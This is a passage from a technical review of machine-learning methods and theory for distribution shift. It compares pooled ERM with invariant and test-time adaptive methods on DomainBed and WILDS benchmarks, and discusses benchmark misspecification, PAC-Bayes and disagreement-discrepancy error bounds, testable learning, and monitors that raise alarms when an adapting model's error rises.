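No competing method beats pooled ERM by a full point under any of the three rules, but changing the rule shifts pooled ERM's own average by up to five points. Most of that change comes from the coloured digits, where pooled ERM scores 52.0%, 34.2% and 58.5% under the three rules. Its average over the other six datasets stays between 68.7% and 70.7%.

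The coloured digits are also why IRM beats pooled ERM when models are chosen using target labels. IRM scores 70.2% on them, against 58.5% for ERM, but trails ERM by 1.8 points on the other six collections. When models are chosen using source images, all nine methods score between 51.5% and 52.0% on the coloured digits, although a predictor that ignored colour could reach 75%. If the hidden domain is the one with reversed colours, choosing by accuracy on held-back source images favours the models that rely on colour most.

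All nine methods output a fixed predictor, so this first comparison tests pooling against invariance and does not test adaptation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz saw promise in models that adapt at test time. The published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* covers fourteen methods, and Zhu and colleagues quote its conclusion that none beats pooled ERM by more than a point.

Pooled ERM has since improved a great deal. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) tunes parts of it that DomainBed had left fixed. It trains until accuracy on held-back source images stops rising, then retrains for the same number of steps on all the source data, including those images. It also starts from better pretrained weights, averages the weights during training, and trains the new final layer before the rest of the network. On the five collections without digits, these changes raised the average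 accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 64.2% to 68.9%. The best earlier method scored 68.1%. Retraining on the held-back images accounts for 1.2 points of the gain.

For a ViT-B, an image transformer, the same approach raised the average from 61.1% to 78.6%. Teterwak and colleagues explain that the pretraining data may resemble the hidden domain more than the source domains do. For example, a network pretrained on photographs, fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs does best if fine-tuning preserves what it learned in pretraining.

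UniDG, a method that updates the model on test data, averages 78.6% with a ViT-B, the same average as ERM++, which keeps its predictor fixed. Their results differ widely on some collections: UniDG is 3.9 points ahead on VLCS, and ERM++ is 5.0 points ahead on Terra Incognita. ERM++ also started from newer pretrained weights than earlier work usually used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating. A fixed predictor can match an updated one on average, but these results don't show whether updating would improve ERM++ as well.

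Pretraining also makes it less clear what counts as an unseen domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalisation doesn't explicitly cover pretrained weights, and warns that test information may leak. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that older test sets were designed to differ strictly in style from the training images, but today's web-scale datasets cover so many domains that they may include the test domains. In 2020, pooled ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 85.7% on PACS. Zhu and colleagues reached 98.6% by training only a linear classifier on the features of a large CLIP network, which may well have seen many sketches and cartoons in pretraining.

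### Predictors that use information about the domain

Dubey and colleagues tested their domain embeddings on the same five collections, using up to 200 unlabelled test images per domain. Accuracy averaged 64.1%, against 62.9% for pooled ERM and 63.8% for the best invariant method. The 1.2-point gain over pooled ERM is small relative to the stated uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.6 points. Pooled ERM also scores 1.3 points lower in their comparison than in Teterwak and colleagues' table.

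They considered these collections too small for a fair test and built Geo-YFCC, which contains 1.1 million Flickr photographs in 1,261 categories. Each of its 62 countries is a domain, with 40 for training, 7 for validation and 15 for testing. Accuracy on the test countries rose from 22.4% with pooled ERM to 23.4% with the embeddings, while the two invariant methods they tried scored 21.8%.

In a control experiment, accuracy fell to 21.3% when each test country received another country's embedding, which shows that the network used the embeddings. Most of the gain doesn't require a specially trained embedding, since averaging the pooled model's features over each country's images gave 23.0% accuracy.

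The embeddings may help mainly by showing which classes are common in each domain. In Geo-YFCC, "temple" is the most frequent class in Cambodia but rare in the United States. Dubey and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which each domain has its own set of common classes. When the other classes were very rare, the embeddings raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 points when the classes were more balanced.

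Gupta and colleagues tested in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), which gives the predictor earlier unlabelled inputs as context, on four collections. These include FEMNIST (handwritten characters, with one domain per writer), Camelyon17 (tissue images from several hospitals, for tumour detection) and Tiny ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs). They also ran Tent, which minimises entropy.

| Collection | Pooled ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 inputs | Tent, 100 inputs |
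|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 83.3% |
| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 94.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 89.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 2.1% |

On FEMNIST the gain comes from adaptation. Without context, ICRM does no better than pooled ERM, but with 25 characters by the same writer it reaches 87.2%. Accuracy for the worst writer rises from 59.0% to 70.6%. The same transformer trained without context scored 77.4%, so the larger network doesn't explain the gain. Gupta and colleagues also trained a version on sequences that mixed characters by different writers, and it reached only 80.9%, so most of the gain depends on training with one writer's characters at a time.

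On Camelyon17, ICRM is 23 points ahead of pooled ERM before it has seen any images from the new hospital, and seeing them as context makes it slightly worse. With unlimited data, the two methods would make the same predictions when there is no context, so the gain must come from how training on sequences shapes the network in practice. The version trained on mixed sequences did just as well on Camelyon17 and Tiny ImageNet-C. Camelyon17 also has only one test hospital, so it is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

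On PACS, Zhu and colleagues used a short description, such as "a pencil sketch", as the domain information. They froze a pretrained image network and trained a linear classifier on its features, with or without the encoded description. The table lists accuracy without the description first, then with it. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are networks pretrained on images without labels.

| Pretrained network | Small | Medium | Large |
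|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0% → 95.4% | 96.7% → 96.8% | 98.6% → 98.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.6% → 89.0% | 93.8% → 94.1% | 96.1% → 96.3% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% → 93.3% | 91.3% → 94.0% | 95.4% → 96.2% |

Zhu and colleagues expected the gains to shrink as networks got larger, in line with their theorem about richer hypothesis classes. CLIP and DINOv2 followed this pattern. With DINOv3 the medium network gained most, because its accuracy on photographs rose from 79.6% to 90.8%. In a linear classifier, the description can only add a fixed amount to each class's score, so a jump that large suggests that the network's features were good but the classifier balanced the classes badly for photographs.

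The gain was far larger where people label the same thing differently. In Zhu and colleagues' data, four or five people rated each sentence on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and they often disagreed. A language model trained on the sentences alone matched 49.1% of the ratings, and three other methods that saw only the sentence did no better. When the model also received a twelve-item profile of the rater, including age, region, income and politics, it matched 90.5%.

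The result is strong evidence that the best label depends on the annotator, but weaker evidence about new annotators. Twelve personal details can nearly identify someone, and Zhu and colleagues don't say that the 878 test annotators were absent from the training data. If many of them were present, the model may have learned their individual habits. The profile also helps in a different way than it does on PACS. On frozen language features, adding the profile raised a linear classifier's accuracy only from 45.9% to 46.4%, but a small neural network's from 55.1% to 78.5%. A fixed shift for each annotator is therefore not enough, because the profile's effect on the label depends on the sentence.

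The Amazon reviews are a stricter test of what unlabelled data can do, because the 1,334 test reviewers were new and the model saw only their other reviews. Average accuracy rose by just 1.2 points, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. Zhu and colleagues also cite Sagawa and others (2022), who found across ten datasets that methods using unlabelled data often failed to beat a strong pooled ERM.

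### Updating when no labels can guide the settings

In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, Tent raised accuracy by more than 20 points on Camelyon17 but left the model nearly useless on Tiny ImageNet-C, where accuracy had already fallen to 1.6% with 25 images. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that Tent helped on every type of corruption in a similar collection, as long as the images arrived in random order. Differences in network, batch size and step size could each explain the conflicting results, and a user without labels couldn't tell whether Tent was helping or hurting.

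*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that final performance depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes through the test data, for every model and method studied. With careful tuning, very simple methods matched sophisticated ones. It was best to update the normalisation layers in convolutional networks and all the weights in vision transformers. The paper recommends tuning on a separate set of corruptions and keeping the settings fixed for other datasets. It also recommends starting from the most robust model available, because improving a weak model is of little use to someone who could have deployed a better one.

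Many users have no such separate set. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, therefore chose the settings of existing updating methods using surrogates, scores that a user can compute without test labels. Surrogates worked reasonably well in most scenarios, but the only strategies that worked consistently used some supervision, either a few labelled test cases or the pretraining data. The only method that was robust to how they chose the settings restores the original weights at every step, which prevents errors from accumulating but also prevents the method from learning from earlier batches.

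Entropy can be a misleading surrogate for accuracy because a collapsed model has very low entropy. It can mislead even without collapse. In Shamsi and colleagues' experiment, the run with the lowest entropy ranked fourth of five in accuracy.

A user with a few labelled cases can avoid the worst settings. With 100 cases, the standard error of a setting's measured accuracy is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to reject a collapsed model but too large to separate two good settings. The user could also train on those labels, as Gui and colleagues did, so a fair comparison should give the frozen model the same labels.

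### Whether the benchmarks can show a difference

Zhu and colleagues argue that pooled ERM is strong because the standard image benchmarks contain little posterior drift, so domain information would give an ideal predictor almost no help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similarly observed that in every DomainBed collection except the coloured digits, the domain probably carries no information about the true labelling rule.

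The scores confirm this only for PACS. If a fixed predictor has an error rate of 1.4%, domain information can lower the error by at most 1.4 points. This holds even if CLIP saw similar sketches in pretraining, as long as it hadn't memorised the test images. On Terra Incognita and DomainNet, the best fixed predictors in Teterwak and colleagues' comparison still make errors on more than 30% of images, so domain information could reduce the error there substantially or not at all.

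Benchmarks with few domains can also hide the value of adapting. Most of the DomainBed collections have four domains, so with one held out for testing, an adaptive learner has only three examples of how a domain's inputs relate to its labels. Dubey and colleagues saw their largest gain, 2.5 points, on DomainNet, and suggest that this is because it has more domains. On their artificial dataset, their method's advantage over others also grew as they added training domains.

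Invariant methods face a different problem. Researchers have found that across many models, higher accuracy on the source domains goes with higher accuracy on the hidden domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern reveals a fault in the benchmarks, because if a shortcut did harm in the hidden domain, the models that used it most would do better on the sources and worse on the hidden domain.

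The coloured digits illustrate the argument. Suppose that shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain, that colour does so 85% of the time in the source domains, and that each model follows colour on a share $s$ of the digits and shape on the rest. Its source accuracy is then $75+10s$ percent. If colour is right 80% of the time in the hidden domain, accuracy there is $75+5s$ percent, so the models that use colour most have the highest accuracy in both. If colour is right only 10% of the time, accuracy is $75-65s$ percent and the order reverses. Using colour therefore lowers accuracy in the hidden domain only if colour is less reliable than shape there, which a shift in its reliability doesn't guarantee.

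Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. They then audited leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, the suite that includes Camelyon17 and the Amazon reviews. A well-specified benchmark would expose failures like that of a model trained to find collapsed lungs on X-rays. The model learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it misses patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

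A positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy over a whole test set doesn't prove that shortcuts are harmless for every group of examples in it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* describes a method that searches widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which the correlation doesn't hold. Such a search could always find a group by collecting the examples that the better models happened to get wrong. The paper argues that chance errors don't explain its groups, because the groups are semantically coherent.

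Even on suitable benchmarks, invariant methods may have only a small advantage. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that specialised methods work when the shortcut is simple and shifts strongly, as with digit colour, but may not work when the shifts are subtle and involve many features, as in much of DomainBed. On another version of the coloured digits, IRM scored 72.0% and pooled ERM 69.0% with 500 training images. With 2,000 images, IRM scored 91.0% and pooled ERM 90.0%, and a model trained on grey images reached 93.0%.

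Zhu and Salaudeen argue that benchmarks have different defects, and correcting one may not correct the other. A benchmark can test an adaptive predictor only if the best predictions change between domains and the inputs reveal the change, whereas testing an invariant predictor requires a shortcut that becomes harmful. FEMNIST meets the conditions for testing an adaptive predictor, whether or not it contains a harmful shortcut.

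### What would count against each position

If an adaptive predictor beat pooled ERM on new domains, and both used the same network, pretrained weights and method for choosing hyperparameters, that would be evidence against pooling. The FEMNIST comparison already comes close to meeting these conditions. A larger network would make the test stricter, because some of the adaptive predictor's gain might come from the limits of a small network.

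Failing on a well-specified benchmark when settings are chosen without target labels is a bad sign for invariance methods. On DomainBed's coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8% against 52.0% for pooled ERM when settings were chosen on held-out source images, and 36.3% against 34.2% when they were chosen on held-out source domains. All of these scores are far from the 75% that a colour-blind predictor could reach. The principle may be right, but the methods can't yet apply it to an unseen domain.

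Swapping a predictor's unlabelled test sample for one from another domain is the decisive check on whether it uses information about the test domain. If accuracy stays the same, as on Camelyon17, the gain comes from something else. Large gains from annotator profiles don't show that unlabelled test data helps, since a profile is not unlabelled test data.

Proponents of updating would have to choose their settings on one family of shifts and then test the method on others, including streams of similar images, where Tent is known to collapse. If the updated model repeatedly did worse than a strong frozen one, the case for updating without labels would be weak.

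The sceptics' theorems concern the worst case, so no accuracy figure can contradict them. They would matter less in practice if success on existing benchmarks reliably predicted success on newly collected domains. Testing that requires many domains. PACS has only four to hold out, and a method no better than its rival would still beat it on all four about 6% of the time.

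## How large the bounds are, and what can be measured instead

Benchmark scores measure performance on the domains in the benchmark, whereas an error bound should also hold for new domains, such as another hospital. The smaller the bound, the more useful it is there. Li and colleagues' bound on the average risk of pooled ERM contains the sampling term $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of source domains. The table gives the value of this term at $\delta=0.05$ for four datasets.

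| Dataset | Source domains | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, with one style held out | 3 | 2.56 |
| Geo-YFCC, photographs by country | 40 | 0.70 |
| Wildlife cameras | 243 | 0.28 |
| Chemistry dataset | 44,930 | 0.02 |

The bound is vacuous on PACS even before we add the training loss and the complexity terms, because an error rate never exceeds 1. Reducing the sampling term to 0.1 takes about 1,970 domains. The chemistry dataset has far more, but the two complexity terms still add about 1 each if a network can memorise random labels for all its training data.

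With three domains, a better proof would not help much. Suppose a finished model makes no mistakes at three randomly drawn hospitals, with unlimited patients from each. It could still be wrong about every patient at 63% of all hospitals, because three random draws would miss all of those hospitals about 5% of the time ($0.37^3$). So no method can guarantee, at 95% confidence, an average error below 63% from three hospitals alone. A stronger guarantee needs an assumption about how much hospitals differ, or data from the new hospital.

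### PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks

Domain adaptation bounds use unlabelled data from the new domain, so they might be tighter than domain generalisation bounds. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) surveys 25 of them. None of the papers that introduced these bounds had computed the whole bound, and 22 of the bounds contain a term that nobody can estimate without labels from the new domain.

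Many of the bounds depend on the VC dimension. For a network with $p$ weights in $l$ layers, this is at least of order $p\,l\log(p/l)$, which is over 100 million for a million weights in ten layers. Such a large VC dimension also makes Gui and colleagues' bound for adapting with a few labels loose when test batches are small.

PAC-Bayes analysis avoids the VC dimension by measuring how far training moves the weights. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a probability distribution $\pi$ over predictors, called the prior. After training it outputs another distribution $\rho$, called the posterior. The guarantee covers the average risk of a predictor drawn at random from $\rho$. For any fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $m$ examples,

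$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}[L_P(f)]\;\le\;\frac1\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}[\hat L_P(f)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)m}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. If both are bell curves of equal width, each centred on its own set of weights, the divergence is the squared distance between the two centres divided by twice the variance.

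With 10,000 examples, a training error of 2%, $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=0.05$, a divergence of 100 gives an error bound of 6%. A divergence of 5,000 gives 104%, which is vacuous because it exceeds 100%. If the prior is centred on random initial weights, a few passes through the data make the divergence very large.

The remedy is a data-dependent prior. Breitholtz and Johansson trained a network for one pass on a share of the source data, typically 30%, and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then trained the same network on all the source data and evaluated the bound on the rest. This is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the examples used to evaluate the bound. A larger share moves the prior closer to the final weights but leaves fewer examples for the evaluation, and the bounds rose again when the share was large.

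They compared four PAC-Bayes bounds on two tasks designed to favour the bounds. Both tasks satisfy covariate shift, and every target input could also occur in the source. The first task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in a mixture of plain and coloured images. The second was to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding. Its source domain combined the CheXpert X-ray collection with a fifth of the ChestX-ray14 collection, and its target was the rest of ChestX-ray14.

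One of the four bounds uses importance weighting, which counts each source example in proportion to how much more common such examples are in the target. ChestX-ray14 supplies 9% of the source X-rays and all of the target ones, so its images get a weight of 11. The weighted source error matches the target error on average, but the weights also multiply the divergence term by 11. In the example with a divergence of 100, this raises the bound from 6% to 27%.

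With a prior that did not depend on the data, all four bounds exceeded 1 on both tasks. Data-dependent priors brought some of them below 1. The lowest was an additive bound, which adds a measure of domain shift to the source error, but computing one of its terms requires target labels. The importance-weighted bound was close to it and was the tightest that a user could compute without target labels.

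The third bound multiplies every source error by the largest weight, so it was looser. The fourth adds a distance between the raw images of the two domains, and this distance was large and did not shrink with training.

In the best result, Breitholtz and Johansson knew the importance weights exactly because they had mixed the datasets themselves, while a hospital would have to estimate them. Their guarantee also covers a network drawn at random from a distribution instead of the one network that the hospital would use. For a shift between datasets that hardly overlap, such as photographs of house numbers and scans of handwritten digits, the weights would be infinite.

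### What a loose bound can still do

A bound above 1 can still show which quantity matters. Li and colleagues' bound implies that a model for new domains should be simpler than one for known domains, and their experiments on six image collections supported this.

Using loose bounds to rank methods is riskier. Bounds of 1.8 for one method and 2.4 for another hold whatever the true error rates are, so comparing them is informative only if they are loose by similar amounts. Breitholtz and Johansson found that their bounds tended to be lower for network designs with lower target error, but they call this evidence inconclusive. Within a single training run, the bound and the target error reached their minimums at different points, so stopping at the lowest bound would have missed the model with the lowest target error. The divergence keeps growing as the weights move away from the prior, even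 while the network is still improving.

Researchers have also used bounds to design algorithms. These can fail because minimising the measurable part of a bound may increase the part that can't be measured. Domain-adversarial training, for example, reduces the distance between domains, but in Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments its accuracy on the target domain rose at first and then slowly fell.

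Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that reweighting the source to resemble the target carries the same danger, because it can raise $\lambda$, the smallest total error that a single predictor can have on both domains, by an arbitrary amount.

This happens in the earlier example of a blood measurement if the target's patients are all healthy. Every rule in that example calls patients below its cut-off ill and those above it healthy. Before reweighting, $\lambda$ is 1%, because a cut-off of 0.97 is right for every target patient and wrong only for the 1% of source patients above 0.99, who are ill. Reweighting leaves only those ill patients in the source. The inputs of the two domains now match, but $\lambda$ is 100%, since any cut-off that is right for one domain's patients is wrong for the other's.

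### Bounding one model's error with a critic

Most domain adaptation bounds cover every predictor in a class, but a hospital needs to know only about the model it has. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the target error of one trained model $f$, using labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Let $D_P(f,c)$ be the share of inputs from domain $P$ on which $f$ and another classifier $c$ disagree. The disagreement discrepancy is

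$$\Gamma(c)=D_T(f,c)-D_S(f,c)$$

If the same true labelling rule $y^*$ applies in both domains, then $L_T(f)=L_S(f)+\Gamma(y^*)$ exactly, because a model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the truth. Nobody can compute $\Gamma(y^*)$ without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic $c$ that agrees with $f$ on the source and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target. They assume that $\Gamma(c)\ge\Gamma(y^*)$, meaning that the truth is no worse for the model than the critic they found. With $m_S$ source examples and $m_T$ target inputs, and hats for sample averages, the following then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

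$$L_T(f)\;\le\;\hat L_S(f)+\hat\Gamma(c)+\sqrt{\frac{(m_S+4m_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,m_S\,m_T}}$$

Suppose the model has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 33% of target inputs. With 10,000 examples from each domain and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is 3.4 points, so the bound is about 38%. With only 68 target images, as in some of their tests, the last term alone is about 19 points.

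The assumption is plausible because the true labels were not chosen to make this particular model fail. Apart from sampling error, though, it is equivalent to the bound itself, so the theorem mainly restates the unknown in a form that an expert can judge. The assumption also requires the labelling rule to stay the same. If two hospitals have identical inputs and opposite labels, $\Gamma(c)$ is zero for every critic, so a model with no source errors gets a bound near zero even though it is wrong about every target patient.

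The critic is a linear classifier that takes either the network's internal features or its class scores as input. The features make the critic more flexible, so the bound is more likely to hold but looser. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) repeated the comparison across image and text datasets with $\delta=0.01$ and added its own tighter version. In the table, the gap is the average difference between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points. A bound is valid if the true error doesn't exceed it.

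| Method | Gap, ordinary training | Valid | Gap, domain-adversarial training | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 28.6% | 8.3 | 20.0% |
| Critic on features | 28.4 | 100% | 18.9 | 100% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.3 | 98.9% | 8.8 | 75.0% |
| ODD, on class scores | 11.9 | 93.4% | 7.4 | 73.3% |

Garg and colleagues proposed thresholded confidence alongside their impossibility result. It estimates error as the share of target inputs on which the model's confidence falls below a threshold set on the source. On average it is closer to the truth than the critic on class scores, but it usually overestimates accuracy, and Rosenfeld and Garg found that such errors grow as the true accuracy falls. The critic on class scores is about 15 points too pessimistic, but Rosenfeld and Garg report that their bound stayed informative even when accuracy dropped by as much as 70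 points.

The drop to 75% after domain-adversarial training happens because the training makes domains hard to tell apart. A critic $c$ that agrees with the model on the source and disagrees on the target can serve as a domain classifier, which assigns an input to the target whenever the critic and the model disagree. This classifier's accuracy is $(1+\Gamma(c))/2$, so if the domains are hard to tell apart, every critic's $\Gamma$ must be small, whatever the model's true error is. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure before testing for it. A hospital should not use such a bound to certify a model whose training reduced the quantity that the bound measures.

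Mishra and Liu tighten the bound by no longer training the critic to disagree on target inputs that resemble source inputs. They train a domain classifier and weight each target input by its estimated probability of coming from the target. They must also assume that the model errs no more often on the target than on the source where the two overlap. Their bound is 3.4 points closer to the truth, but it fails in 6.6% of cases, whereas $\delta=0.01$ allows 1%.

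Part of the remaining problem comes from the loss that trains the critic. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data. A critic increases the discrepancy by disagreeing with the model on any input that is more common in the target than in the source. But with ten classes, the critic that minimises the loss still agrees with the model on inputs whose source density is between 56% and 100% of their target density. This underestimates the discrepancy, so the bound looks tighter than it should.

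Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement part of the loss with $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the critic gives to the model's answer. Their critic achieved the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 tests. They also prove that the new loss finds the largest discrepancy in the limit, but this result fails if the critic's answer is its most probable class. For an input whose density in the source is two thirds of its density in the target, the loss is lowest at $p=0.4$. If the other nine classes share the remaining 60% equally, the model's answer is still the critic's most probable class, so the critic agrees with the model. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever $p$ is below one half would fix this. In their experiments, both losses gave bounds with a higher failure rate than stated when $\delta$ was small.

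### Learners that may refuse

In testable learning, the learner may reject the target's unlabelled sample. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) requires two conditions, each to hold with high probability. If the learner accepts the sample, its predictor must have a target error of at most $\varepsilon$. The learner must accept if the target's inputs have the same distribution as the source's.

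Suppose one temperature cut-off is right at both hospitals, and the source data show that it lies between 37.4 and 37.5 degrees. All the remaining cut-offs give the same answer outside that gap, so the learner only needs to count the target hospital's patients inside it. If 0.5% of them are there, any remaining cut-off has a target error of at most 0.5%, and the learner accepts. If 30% are there, it refuses. The distribution of the target's other temperatures doesn't matter.

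With many input variables, the gap can be too large to be useful unless the sample is enormous. Klivans and colleagues therefore also compare moments, which are averages of products of input variables, such as age times blood pressure. The learner refuses to predict if any moment up to degree $k$ differs noticeably between source and target. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the labelled source data and predicts with its sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if enough moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target. With 100 input variables, there are about 5,000 moments up to degree two and 4.6 million up to degree four.

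The user can make the guarantee as tight as they like by choosing $\varepsilon$, but the learner may take a long time to run and may refuse the target's data. For rules with a flat boundary, such as a weighted sum of test results with a cut-off, and Gaussian source inputs, the running time is $d^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ for $d$ variables if one rule fits both domains perfectly. If none does, it is $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, with an exponent of order 100 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The error guarantee then also includes a constant times $\lambda$, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this dependence. In the example of odd and even thermometer readings, the learner would accept the target's data but, because $\lambda$ is almost 1, might be wrong about every patient.

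Later work by Stavropoulos removes a term from the guarantee. When a standard learner fits the source as well as it can, its target error is at most the lowest source error, plus $\lambda$, plus a measure of how far the inputs differ. Stavropoulos drops the first term by training the predictor to disagree with each rule in the class on the target no more often than that rule errs on the source. Applying this goal to the rule that achieves $\lambda$ limits the predictor's target error to $\lambda$ plus any shortfall from the goal. If the best rule errs on 5% of cases in each domain and the inputs differ by 8 points, the bound falls from 23% to 18%.

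The second condition guarantees acceptance only when there is no shift. According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, 2024), earlier efficient algorithms could refuse everything after a tiny shift, while newer ones tolerate a moderate shift. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends efficient algorithms to some neural networks, including those with one hidden layer.

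All these algorithms restrict the source distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that some restriction is needed, because without one an efficient learner even for flat boundaries would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. They also show that the difficulty disappears if, before seeing the target, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. A hospital could rarely do this, because the chosen inputs may not correspond to real patients it could diagnose.

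### Raising an alarm while the model adapts

A certificate for a fixed model no longer applies once the model updates itself. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a method that monitors a model as it adapts and raises an alarm when its average error since deployment is too far above its source error.

With labels, detecting a rise in error would be a statistical problem. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at a time chosen in advance, so someone who checks it after every batch will eventually see a false alarm. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, wide at first, that all contain the true error at once with a stated probability, so the user can check them as often as they like. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit on the test error exceeds the upper limit on the source error plus a tolerance.

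Without labels, Schirmer and colleagues replace the test error with something smaller that they can measure. They flag an input as a likely error when the model's highest class probability is below a threshold. The share of errors equals the share of flagged inputs, minus the inputs flagged although the model was right, plus the errors that went unflagged. They assume that false flags on the test data are no more common than false flags on the source and unflagged test errors combined. This gives

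$$\text{test error}\;\ge\;\text{share of test inputs flagged}-\text{share of source inputs flagged wrongly}$$

If the monitor flags 30% of test inputs, and 6% of source inputs are flagged even though the model gets them right, the test error is at least 24%, assuming such false flags are no more common on the test data. This assumption can fail if a shift makes the model less confident but leaves its answers right, as slightly blurred images might. Checking it requires labelled test data, but it held in nearly every case in the experiments.

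Adaptation changes the model's confidence. Tent, for example, makes a model more confident, so a fixed threshold would soon flag nothing. Schirmer and colleagues therefore reset the threshold after each update, using 1,000 labelled source images. Resetting the threshold also means the monitor can detect collapse. A collapsed model that gives every input the same label is wrong about most of the source images, so the best threshold flags nearly everything. When the researchers made Tent collapse by using a very high learning rate, the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards.

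The experiments covered five ways of running the model, with and without adaptation, on four streams of images. On photographs with severe noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method. It did not go off on unshifted photographs, or on satellite images whose error rose but remained within the tolerance. For methods that adapt only the last layer, the confidence-based alarm failed under severe noise, so the monitor had to use the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre instead.

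Detection can take much longer if the model fails late, because the monitor tracks the average error since deployment. The alarm level was about 11 points above the source error, because Schirmer and colleagues' formula adds a margin of about 6 points to the 5-point tolerance when the source error is estimated from 1,000 images. If a model matches its source error for 1,000 batches and then becomes 40 points worse, its average error takes about 380 more batches to exceed the alarm level, even with labels for every image. Restarting the monitor regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection is harmful.

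Their guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm, to 20% in these experiments, but not the probability of a missed failure. If a hospital's inputs stay the same and its labelling rule reverses, the model's confidence and the share of flagged patients don't change, so the alarm never sounds. Detecting such a change requires labels from the hospital's own patients.
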